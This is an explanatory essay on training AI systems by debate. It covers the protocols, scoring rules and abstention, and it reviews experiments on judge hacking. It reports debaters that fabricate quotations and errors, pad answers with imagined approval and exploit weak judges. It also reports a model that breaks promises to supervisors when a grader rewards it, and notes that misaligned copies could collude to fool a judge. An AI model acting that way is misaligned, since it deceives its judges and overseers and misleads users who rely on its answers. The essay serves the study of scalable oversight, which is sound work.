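Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are two broad ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from many examples. Debate is built to check the first. They argue that experts can rightly be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to that standard, in a reasonable time, to a layperson who has to check every step.

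The length of the argument is part of the problem, because the expert has to spell out every shortcut for the judge. Suppose the full argument has 50 necessary steps and the judge is 98% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 36% sure of the conclusion. To share the expert's 90% confidence, the judge would have to be 99.8% sure of every step.

Experts may also trust a method simply because it has worked before. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Barnes described two debaters who disagree about how to tackle a physics problem. One says, based only on experience with many problems, that breaking it down by energy is more likely to give the right answer than breaking it down by forces. The other also claims to have tried many problems, but to have done better with forces.

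In principle, the debaters could settle this the way they would settle a count of primes. The first would say how often the energy method had worked in each half of its past problems, and the second would challenge one half. They would keep splitting the challenged half until one problem was left, which would take about 20 splits for a million problems. But a model that has picked up a habit from a million problems probably has no record of how each one went, so it can't supply the figures. Barnes called the procedure impractical because somebody would have to go back through the training data whenever such a claim came up.

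While choosing questions for their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues came across one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed conclusively what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The researchers decided to avoid such questions, since they didn't expect debate to work when a debater can only say "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence". That was sensible for finding faults in the rules, but it means we can learn little from their debates about true answers that have evidence but no convincing explanation. Since the slinky's behaviour is counterintuitive, a judge who heard only arguments would probably have preferred a wrong answer.

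Questions like this may be common in the work that developers most want help with. Buhl and colleagues' safety case is about an AI agent that does AI research, a field where they think the problem is especially plausible. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau gave the example of asking which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. An experienced researcher may answer that well but have little to say in defence of the answer.

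Barnes hoped to fill this gap with imitative generalisation, in which training produces a written guide to what the model has learned. Suppose the task is to label dog breeds. People who know little about dogs would follow a candidate guide, and training would search for the guide that led them to the most correct labels on photographs whose breeds are known. It would also mark down guides that people found implausible. If every husky in those photographs stands on snow, "call it a husky if there is snow" would get the labels right, but people would find the rule implausible. A judge could then consult the guide instead of the data. Barnes said in 2021 that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work. The main difficulty was finding a form for the guide that people could understand and that training could improve as easily as it improves a neural network.

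### Correct arguments with no slack

Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments whose conclusions small errors could overturn, even when the arguments are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. In code review, for example, a programmer with correct code would lose unless they supplied enough tests that the code still looked sound when the reviewer doubted any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on combining many imprecise claims in exactly the right way. That suspicion is well justified for a forecast built from fifty rough estimates, but less so for a careful proof, which also needs every step, because each step is either right or wrong.

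The first debater needs only one sturdy argument for its answer, and training rewards it for finding one. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a sturdy version exists whenever the claims at the bottom of the argument have enough independent evidence. The construction, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, replaces a single claim with a majority vote among several. If each piece of evidence has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three independent pieces is wrong less than 3% of the time.

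The pieces of evidence have to be independent, though. Three newspaper reports of one experiment are no better than one report. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if evidence is independent, and how often independent evidence exists. A debater trained under these rules would do best on truths that many independent sources support, and might learn to avoid a truth that rests on a single decisive measurement.

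### Honest probabilities

A win-or-lose rule discourages calibrated answers, meaning answers whose stated confidence matches how often such answers turn out to be right. A debater who claims 99.99% usually beats one who correctly says 98%. Even when the right figure is 60%, a debater who says 100% wins 60% of debates against one who says 60%. Self-play under this rule would teach both debaters to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

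The remedy that Barnes and Christiano chose is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which no figure scores better on average than the correct probability. One example gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened:

| Debater's estimate | Score if the claim is true (98% of the time) | Score if it is false (2%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
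| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The overconfident debater still scores higher than the honest one in 98 of 100 debates, but only by 0.02 each time. In the other two it scores 5.3 lower, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

Irving and colleagues noticed a related problem with win-or-lose rewards. A Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble, and might do so on a subtle argument that turns out to matter, which would be useful, or on a misleading one. They suggest that the judge could give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that a debater would lose points for a gamble that made its position worse on average. The drawback is that the judge has to decide how well each side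 did as well as who won.

A good scoring rule can't fix a bad judge, because in a debate it scores the debater's estimate against the judge's verdict, not the truth. Suppose the judge accepts true claims 95% of the time and never accepts false ones. The judge will then accept a claim that is 98% likely to be true only 93.1% of the time. The debater scores best on average by estimating 93.1%, so it learns to predict the judge's verdict.

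Calibrated debaters also need a way to express how their doubts are connected. An honest debater may know that at least one of two claims by its opponent is false, but not which one. If it has to rate each claim separately, it will say 50% for each, which suggests a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore ask for the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, so the honest debater can answer 50% for the first and 0% for the second.

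The rules of the original game can also discourage a true answer supported by several weak pieces of evidence, because a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater overstated its confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that this would need testing.

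Debaters can also hedge in words. Barnes told Filan that the team had stopped asking judges whether a claim was true and had started asking which of two answers was better. Under that question, "Probably this, but possibly that" can beat a confident answer. The hedging debater still has to show the judge that the confident answer is overconfident, which may be hard if the debater's doubts come from experience.

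### "I don't know"

Sometimes the true answer to a question is that nobody in the debate can settle it. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for saying so only if that claim holds up against the opponent's objections.

In the vacation debate, Alice might say that nobody can choose with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this by finding an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

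For a more exact version, suppose two debaters argue about who would win a board game from a certain position, and the debate may last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will go on too long to tell. They play it out, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be answered. Otherwise, Alice's claim stands. Alice has to be able to force a long game against an opponent who wants a short one. It isn't enough that long games are possible, since professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed artificial ones of more than 10^47.

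The opponent's right to object matters because no fixed reward for claiming ignorance would suit every question. The win rates in this table are invented. The last two columns show which answer earns the first debater the most if claiming ignorance always wins at the same rate.

| Question | True answer wins | Best false answer wins | Best answer if ignorance wins 65% | Best answer if ignorance wins 80% |
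|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 90% | 10% | True | True |
| The worked example, perfect opponent | 70% | 5% | True | Ignorance |
| The worked example, weak opponent | 70% | 77% | False | Ignorance |
| An expert's hunch | 30% | 60% | Ignorance | Ignorance |

Developers want the true answer in the first two rows and an admission of ignorance in the last two. To get that, an admission of ignorance would have to win less than 70% of the time in the second row and more than 77% in the third. Irving and colleagues call this a problem of balance. They thought developers might not notice failures like the one in the third row.

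Letting the opponent object makes the reward depend on the question, but it can also reward a false answer more than "I don't know". In the row for the expert's hunch, the second debater can attack "I don't know" by defending the false answer. If that works as often for the second debater as for the first, "I don't know" wins only 40% of the time, and the first debater would do better to give the false answer, which wins 60%. So "I don't know" may be a safe answer only where no false answer persuades the judge more than half the time. The board game avoids this problem because the judge can count the moves.

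Experiments often don't let debaters answer "I don't know". Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they could not concede or abandon the statements assigned to them, so their results can't show whether judges would reward that answer when it is justified.

### Abstaining or giving a false answer

Suppose a debate-trained model can defend the true answer to 80 of 100 questions. If it abstains on the other 20, it is less useful, but all its answers are true. If it instead gives falsehoods that are easier to defend, a fifth of its answers are wrong, with no indication of which ones. The wrong answers would also tend to be about matters of expert judgement, which users are least able to check.

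Brown-Cohen and colleagues are describing the milder case when they say that their protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. But the July 2026 rules require the first debater to open with yes or no, so any abstaining is up to the developers. They can tell from the first debater's payoff that training as a whole has failed, but the payoff is less useful for identifying the questions on which the model should have abstained.

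Barnes told Filan that a trained debater, when asked a question directly, would give the sort of answer it could support in a debate. That answer is hopefully true, but when the model can't support the truth, it will give a different answer unless it has also learned from the rules to say that it doesn't know.

Even when a model really does abstain, the harm goes beyond a few missing answers. Irving and colleagues worry that developers will be less likely to use debate if it makes models weaker than other training methods do. They argue that a stronger model whose answers nobody can explain may be less trustworthy, and that waiting a while for a safer one could be acceptable. That argument is more convincing when the gap in ability is modest than when the safer model can't offer any research judgement at all.

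Training may also discourage true warnings. Barnes described a debate in which one copy of a model proposes a plan and the other objects that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The judge rejects the plan if the objector can support this claim, and accepts the plan if the objector can't and the plan otherwise looks good. An objector that recognises the danger only from experience would lose, and training would reward the false answer that the plan is safe. To prevent this, the rules would have to put the burden of proof on the debater who calls the plan safe, but the judge would then also reject some safe plans.

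## What have first debaters learned in training experiments?

To check whether winning more debates makes the first debater right more often, researchers can train it on questions with known answers and use those answers only to measure accuracy. Accuracy should rise along with reward if the debater is learning to solve problems. If reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the debater is hacking the judge, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors.

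### Debaters with assigned answers

This check wasn't possible in early training experiments, because the researchers decided which answer each debater would defend. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained copies of Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. One copy had to defend the correct answer to a question and the other a tempting wrong one. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultants, which argued unopposed, also became more persuasive with training, but training them did not make the judge more accurate.

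The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as they had at the start of training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose writers never saw each other's arguments.

### Training with no opponent

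Several 2026 studies let a model choose its own answers and train against a judge, with no opponent, which shows what an opponent would have to prevent. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this approach is structurally flawed because once a judge has seen an answer, its verdict doesn't reliably track whether the answer is right.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems, in twelve pairings of model and frozen judge. Averaged over repeated runs, no pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The judge came to accept more answers in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded this. These are some of the changes over 150 training steps:

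| Model in training | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

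Even the best judge in the table made elementary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. An opponent could easily have refuted the answer by checking the addition.

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about 5 points, so the judge was the reason its accuracy had stayed flat. The smaller model gained too little to detect, so its failure to improve with a judge may have had other causes. But its accuracy didn't collapse the way it had with the weakest judge.

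Wang found that a judge's own skill predicted judge hacking better than the model's strength relative to the judge, which people often assume makes hacking worse. The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the smaller the share of wrong answers it eventually fell for. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge fell for wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller judge had the bigger advantage over the model it was judging. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations properly, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

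The first weakness a model exploits may also be predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the weakness with the highest product.

### Adding an opponent

The strongest evidence that an opponent helps comes from Kenton and colleagues. Their problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues trained the model in three ways and compared the best accuracy that each reached on problems it hadn't trained on:

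| What set the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no opponent | 72.6% | 3 |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| The correct answer | 77.3% | 1 |

The last row shows roughly the best result that training could have achieved. Learning from the judge alone left the model's peak accuracy 4.7 points below that, and adding an opponent recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45%.

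The advantage is small, and its size is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they say this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The debate runs also used different limits on critique length, and one used a different prompt.

Without an opponent, accuracy peaked and then fell while reward kept rising. With an opponent, both rose, and accuracy then stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues could find the peaks only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than one that reaches the same peak and then declines.

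They also tracked the judge with a coefficient that is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time, but the model learns nothing from its verdicts. The coefficient fell steadily without an opponent but held up for much longer with one.

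To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the first debater's solutions. This complicates the comparison with the runs without an opponent, because slower learning might delay hacking by itself. Those runs differed from one another only in their random seeds, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

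The researchers tested whether the debaters were still improving by playing each saved version against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The second debater seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the first after about 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. The researchers found no clear signs of the cycles in which debaters forget how to expose lies. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the test wouldn't show whether a debater had forgotten how to answer much older tactics.

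### What the two debaters learned to write

When trained without an opponent, the model learned to add remarks to its solutions written as if by the judge or an approving opponent. About 90% of its solutions included such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also wrote with unearned authority, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

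In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed. How many orders are possible for the typing still to be done?

The model answered 128 by counting the 2^7 possible sets of the first seven letters left on the pile and assuming that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive in the afternoon after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 has *k* + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over all the cases gives 704. The model included imagined approval from both an opponent and the judge around its wrong answer. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

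When the first debater faced a real opponent, its solutions from late in training did not contain this kind of padding, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called problems flawed. In one debate, it had to find the smallest possible value of an algebraic expression and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. It had relied on a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a cubic equation to have three real solutions. In under 100 words, the second debater pointed out that the equation had only one real solution at the claimed minimum, so the expression could never take that value. The judge rejected the answer.

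Debate is supposed to reward finding errors, but the second debater also learned habits that had little to do with finding them. It complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers, and this sometimes won a few of the judge's votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

Kenton and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of the problems to see which skills carry over to new ones. The model trained on correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, and the gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a first debater could learn a persuasive trick on a few questions and then use it on the others.

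### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The model without an opponent hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further.

The debaters behaved worse in the later turns. The second debater invented quotations from the first debater's solution and falsely accused it of misreading the question. When the first debater could reply, it answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, and the extra turn improved the opening solutions, which are the part of the debate that developers want to keep.

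In another test, researchers told the first debater to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it mostly obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, its peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. Their explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than inventing a convincing error.

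This also happened without an opponent, so it isn't specific to debate. At first, the judge's verdicts alone were good enough to teach the model to ignore the instruction, and it started hacking the judge only later. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told both debaters to mislead. The first debater still reached about the same peak accuracy, but the second kept fabricating errors and the judge kept believing them. The second debater had no incentive to stop, since a fabricated error that convinced the judge earned the same reward as a real one.

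Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal a model has learned, and they left learned misbehaviour for future work.

### Limiting the length of critiques

The second debater sees the first debater's solution before attacking it, while the first has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. In the early runs without word limits, this advantage helped the second debater win almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues report that the first debater's accuracy collapsed. They now think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the debaters.

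The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalise longer ones in proportion to the excess. The second debater could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the second debater became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

In the worked example's terms, the word limit maintains the true answer's win rate, *t*, by making spurious attacks less effective. But it may also make real refutations less effective, which raises *f*, the rate at which a false answer still wins after the opponent has found its flaw. A hundred words were enough for the cubic equation but may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw in a long research report.

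Other changes didn't work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than judging one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The same could happen in debates where both sides propose answers, although the solutions here came with no arguments against them. Making the model write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster. Early debates that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent.

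### Convincing the judge of the truth

The second debater might have stopped improving because it couldn't recognise errors. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the first debater and trained the second using the correct answers. They tried two rewards. When the second debater was rewarded for saying correctly whether each solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well, including on new problems. When it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it learned only slowly.

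So the second debater could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick to its first impression. They didn't test these explanations. Either would also weaken the second debater in ordinary debate training, where it learns from the same judge without being given correct answers.

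The task was harder than a normal debate in one respect, because the second debater also had to persuade the judge to accept correct solutions. Still, the result suggests that making the second debater better at mathematics wouldn't be enough, and that the judge also has to be able to revise its judgment for good reasons.

### Better answers despite worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the verdicts got worse. That experiment also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge, but the problems were easier. The model could already solve most of them, so the team limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement.

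The first debater's solutions became more accurate, and with the weaker judge they were more accurate than those of a model trained without an opponent. The second debater learned to denounce solutions in harsh, emotive language, whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the second debater had two turns, it often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only at the end, when the first debater could no longer reply. With a judge as capable as the debaters, there was no clear difference between training with and without an opponent. The training curves come from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the differences.

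It may seem odd that a first debater could improve while the judge got worse at judging. But training depends on how much more often correct solutions win than incorrect ones, not on how often the verdicts are right. Here is an invented example:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct | 70% | 85% |
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts an incorrect solution | 50% | 5% |
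| Judge's verdicts that are right | 78% | 40% |
| First debater's average reward | 0.78 | 0.26 |

By the end of training, the judge is wrong more often than right. But a correct solution still wins six times as often as an incorrect one, so training pushes the first debater towards correct solutions. The first debater's reward has fallen by two thirds while its accuracy has risen. A falling reward in a debate can mean that the opponent has become harder to beat, so a developer who watched only the reward might stop a run that was working.

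This can't go on forever, because the difference vanishes once the second debater wins nearly every time. The second debater's attacks may also work better on correct solutions than on incorrect ones, for instance if correct solutions to a hard problem tend to be longer and contain more to criticize. The first debater would then learn to avoid correct solutions.

### Does the opponent need training?

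In the original argument for debate, the opponent improves along with the first debater, so the first can't rely on old tricks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 how much this matters. Its researchers imitated the effect of training, without training any models, by using best-of-*n*, which means sampling *n* attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation.

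One experiment used 28 programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which comes to about 52,500 pieces of text for each question. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then choose solutions that did well against ordinary critiques, which stand in for an untrained opponent, or against the most damaging critiques, which stand in for a trained one.

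Choosing programming solutions with the judge alone produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique fixed this, as it did for proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where letting the model think more worked better than debate.

However, choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the solutions. An ordinary critic prompted to find fault did about as well as an optimised one.

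In one programming problem, a better critique led the judge to reject a wrong solution. The program had to compute how many moves, on average, a marker moving at random between connected points takes to visit them all. The solution used a formula that happened to fit the example in the question. A weak critique tried the formula on one centre with two points attached and wrongly concluded that its result of 6 was right. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tried the same case and said that the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the stronger critique was right that the formula failed but had made an arithmetic error.

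Half of the ten programming problems benefited from optimised critiques, usually because a stronger critic could work out a counterexample. On one problem where no critic found a counterexample, optimisation made results worse. In a follow-up analysis, using many critiques of each solution helped a lot, mostly because averaging them made the judge's score less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

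Scoring solutions by their most damaging critique can favor an incorrect solution over a correct one. Suppose three critiques of a correct solution leave the judge 80%, 75% and 30% confident in it, and three critiques of an incorrect solution leave the judge 60%, 55% and 40% confident in it. The correct solution has the higher average, 62% against 52%. But if only the most damaging critique counts, the incorrect solution scores higher, 40% against 30%, because one critique of the correct solution happened to be misleading.

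If this result held for real training, the first debater could train against a fixed critic. That would be simpler and take less compute, and the critic couldn't learn to hack the judge. It would also mean that most of the benefit of debate comes from giving the judge a critique, rather than from training two debaters against each other.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't think its results settle the question. Its estimates get noisier as it optimises the critic harder, so it could have missed a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy, or the solutions optimised too weakly, for the first debater to start beating the fixed critic. Best-of-*n* works on one question at a time and can select only from what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can find tricks that the original model would almost never have tried and apply them across thousands of questions. A first debater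 that learns to fool a fixed judge might well learn to get past a fixed critic too.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. In early runs, they found that training with a critic that didn't learn gave no better results than training with no opponent, and they concluded that training the two debaters together was essential. But these experiments were preliminary, and the frozen critics were different models from the debaters, so they may have been worse critics. A proper test would train a first debater for a long time against a frozen copy of itself acting as critic, and compare it with one trained by self-play. Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator training doesn't provide useful evidence here, since neither debater learned much.

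### Tests that come with an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks whose answers researchers can check, such as mathematics, code, puzzles with one solution, or multiple-choice questions about a story. Debate is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics largely because they needed correct answers to measure the results, and they say that moving to less clear-cut tasks is a priority for future work.

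A competition problem has one final answer, so a judge who doubts a solution can try to solve the problem independently. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. It is harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in a research proposal or a literature review, where a flaw may be a matter of degree.

Scoring only the final answer also makes mathematics a strange test of debate, because the judge is supposed to accept a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. If the second debater finds an error, the judge still has to determine whether the final answer is right, which can mean solving the whole problem. In theory, a debate judge should only have to check one disputed step.

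Without an answer key, developers will also need some other way to notice hacking. The win rate easily exposes a second debater that wins nearly every debate, but not a slow drift towards persuasive errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a smaller judge and using a more powerful one as a stand-in for the truth. Arnesen and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they showed their models' arguments to a different judge, win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had learned tricks that worked on one judge, which a second judge could reveal, though it couldn't reveal a trick that works on both.

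Competition problems also leave out some of the hardest cases for debate. Their solutions are short enough for the second debater to read in full, so an argument is unlikely to contain a flaw that nobody can find. Each correct answer also has a proof, so the first debater never has to defend an answer it learned only from experience. These experiments mostly test whether an opponent can make up for an unreliable judge. Nobody has yet run a comparable test in which the true answer is hard to defend or the false one is hard to refute.

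## What is lost when the model answers with no opponent?

After training, a developer can let the model answer questions by itself, so the user gets the first debater's opening answer with no debate after it. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on this kind of answer during training, scoring only the opening solution to problems the model hadn't trained on. At the peak of debate training, about a quarter of those solutions were still wrong.

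An opponent could expose some of the model's errors. Researchers disagree about whether to keep using one after training, partly because they want different things from debate.

### The case for dropping the opponent

Irving and colleagues thought that after training "it suffices to stop after step 2", when the debaters have stated their answers. A model that acts in the world, for instance by operating a robot, needs one debate per action during training, but once trained it can act without debating. They saw alignment as a problem to solve during training, since it is hard to repair a model's incentives afterwards. Developers would discard the opponent after training, as they discard the second network that many reinforcement learning methods train to estimate how well the model is doing.

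They also thought strong models might learn to argue against their own ideas in private and suggested that a model could simulate a debate before answering. The objections would then improve the answer, though the user still wouldn't see them.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues also keep only the first answer. They want a model that does the task correctly and as intended, and they use the debate only to give that model an accurate reward. So they can train with an opponent that users would not want to hear from, and they consider the debate to be working properly even when that opponent lies. In their transcripts, the second debater wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which users would soon learn to skip if it came with every answer.

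Kenton and colleagues have another reason to concentrate on training. A debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. Training can start from a model that isn't misaligned enough to do this, and then reward each copy for beating the other. Kenton and colleagues also see a possible use for debate after training, in AI control, which means limiting the harm that a possibly misaligned model can do. For that, they would train the model to debate first, then sometimes run the full debate during deployment to catch bad behaviour.

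### The case for keeping it

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the second debater running after training. Their motivating example is a model that drafts laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A low average error rate doesn't protect a company whose contract contains such a mistake. Their theorems guarantee that the right side is likely to win when an honest debater argues for it, but they don't cover an opening answer that nobody has attacked.

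Under the paper's rule for using the trained model, the debate still runs but no person judges it, and the user trusts the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw. This saves human time, which the paper treats as the scarce resource. During training, a false objection loses because a person checks the disputed step. In use nobody checks that step, so the second debater can block even a correct answer with a false objection.

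The rule works if the second debater objects only when it expects a person to agree. The second debater that Kenton and colleagues trained rarely conceded by the end, so users following this rule would trust almost nothing. A developer would need either a judge model to rule on each objection or a critic with different incentives. A critic trained on the correct answers, as in their test with a frozen first debater, could raise useful objections. But it would have learned on problems with known answers, and nobody has tested whether it would also work on questions without them.

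Untrained critics that are free to agree can help too. One comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the same base model for the critic and the judge, and varied the judge's size and prompt. The judge's score hardly changed across the four combinations with debate, but it depended on size and prompt when only one side argued. At the larger size, with the simpler prompt, the independent critic still raised macro-F1 by 7.3 points.

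Cost is a weak reason to drop the critic when an answer matters. Arcadia Alignment put the cost of generating the 52,500 pieces of text for one of its questions at about $500, or roughly a cent each. Critiques of a long research project would cost far more, but the project itself would also cost far more.

Buhl and colleagues would go furthest. They would have every answer and action debated after training and keep updating the model on the verdicts, in a setting where a few errors do little damage.

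### What the user no longer sees

In the vacation debate, a user who gets only the direct answer reads "Alaska" and doesn't learn that Bali would have been warmer, or that the passport is the reason to rule it out. If the model is wrong about the passport, the user has no cue to correct it.

The loss is larger when the answer is long. Irving and colleagues imagine asking for a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing has been. In a debate, the judge would see only small parts of it, and the opponent could warn about bad consequences without revealing the rest. Without an opponent, the user gets all 100 pages and no warning about which ones to doubt.

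The user also can't tell which answers were close calls. In training, one solution may win all eight of the judge's votes and another only five, but as direct answers they look equally finished. The model learned to write them that way under instructions to prepare for an opponent who would look for any error, and to make its reasoning easy to follow for a judge who might be less capable.

An objection to every answer wouldn't restore this information. Kenton and colleagues tried a better approach in one prompt, which told the second debater that if it couldn't find a mistake, it should point out the part of the solution that most deserved attention. That could help a reader even when the answer was correct. But the difference disappeared during training, and debaters given this prompt ended up nitpicking like the others.

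Finally, the model is no longer penalized for a false answer. During training, losing a debate made the model less likely to give similar answers. In use, it may meet unfamiliar questions, or behave differently because it has noticed that nobody is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke an explicit promise to its supervisor 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after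 learning that it rewarded honesty.

In debate training, a judge who has just heard the opponent grades the model. A model that has learned to please that judge might be truthful only when it expects a judge who will hear an opponent.

Irving and colleagues saw a related problem during training itself. Developers are safer if the debaters stay honest, and also if debate corrects a debater that suddenly turns dishonest. If only the honesty protects them, a large enough disturbance could leave them with no protection. Developers who drop the opponent after training choose to rely on honesty alone. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to make models robust to new situations, and they expected developers to need other methods for that.

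### Which errors would the same opponent catch?

An invented example helps to test whether the gap between defensible and true answers matters most once the opponent has gone. A trained model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are true, 60 are false but refutable, and 40 are false and hard to refute. The opponent from training catches 80% of the refutable errors and 5% of the hard ones, and wrongly objects to 10% of the true answers.

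If the developer keeps this opponent running, it flags 48 + 2 + 90 = 140 answers, 50 of them false. Of the 860 that pass, another 50 are false. Without the opponent, all 100 false answers pass unmarked.

The flags help a reader with limited time. Someone who can check 140 answers would find about 14 false ones by picking at random, and 50 by following the flags. This assumes the reader can tell a good objection from a bad one, which is hard on the questions debate is meant for.

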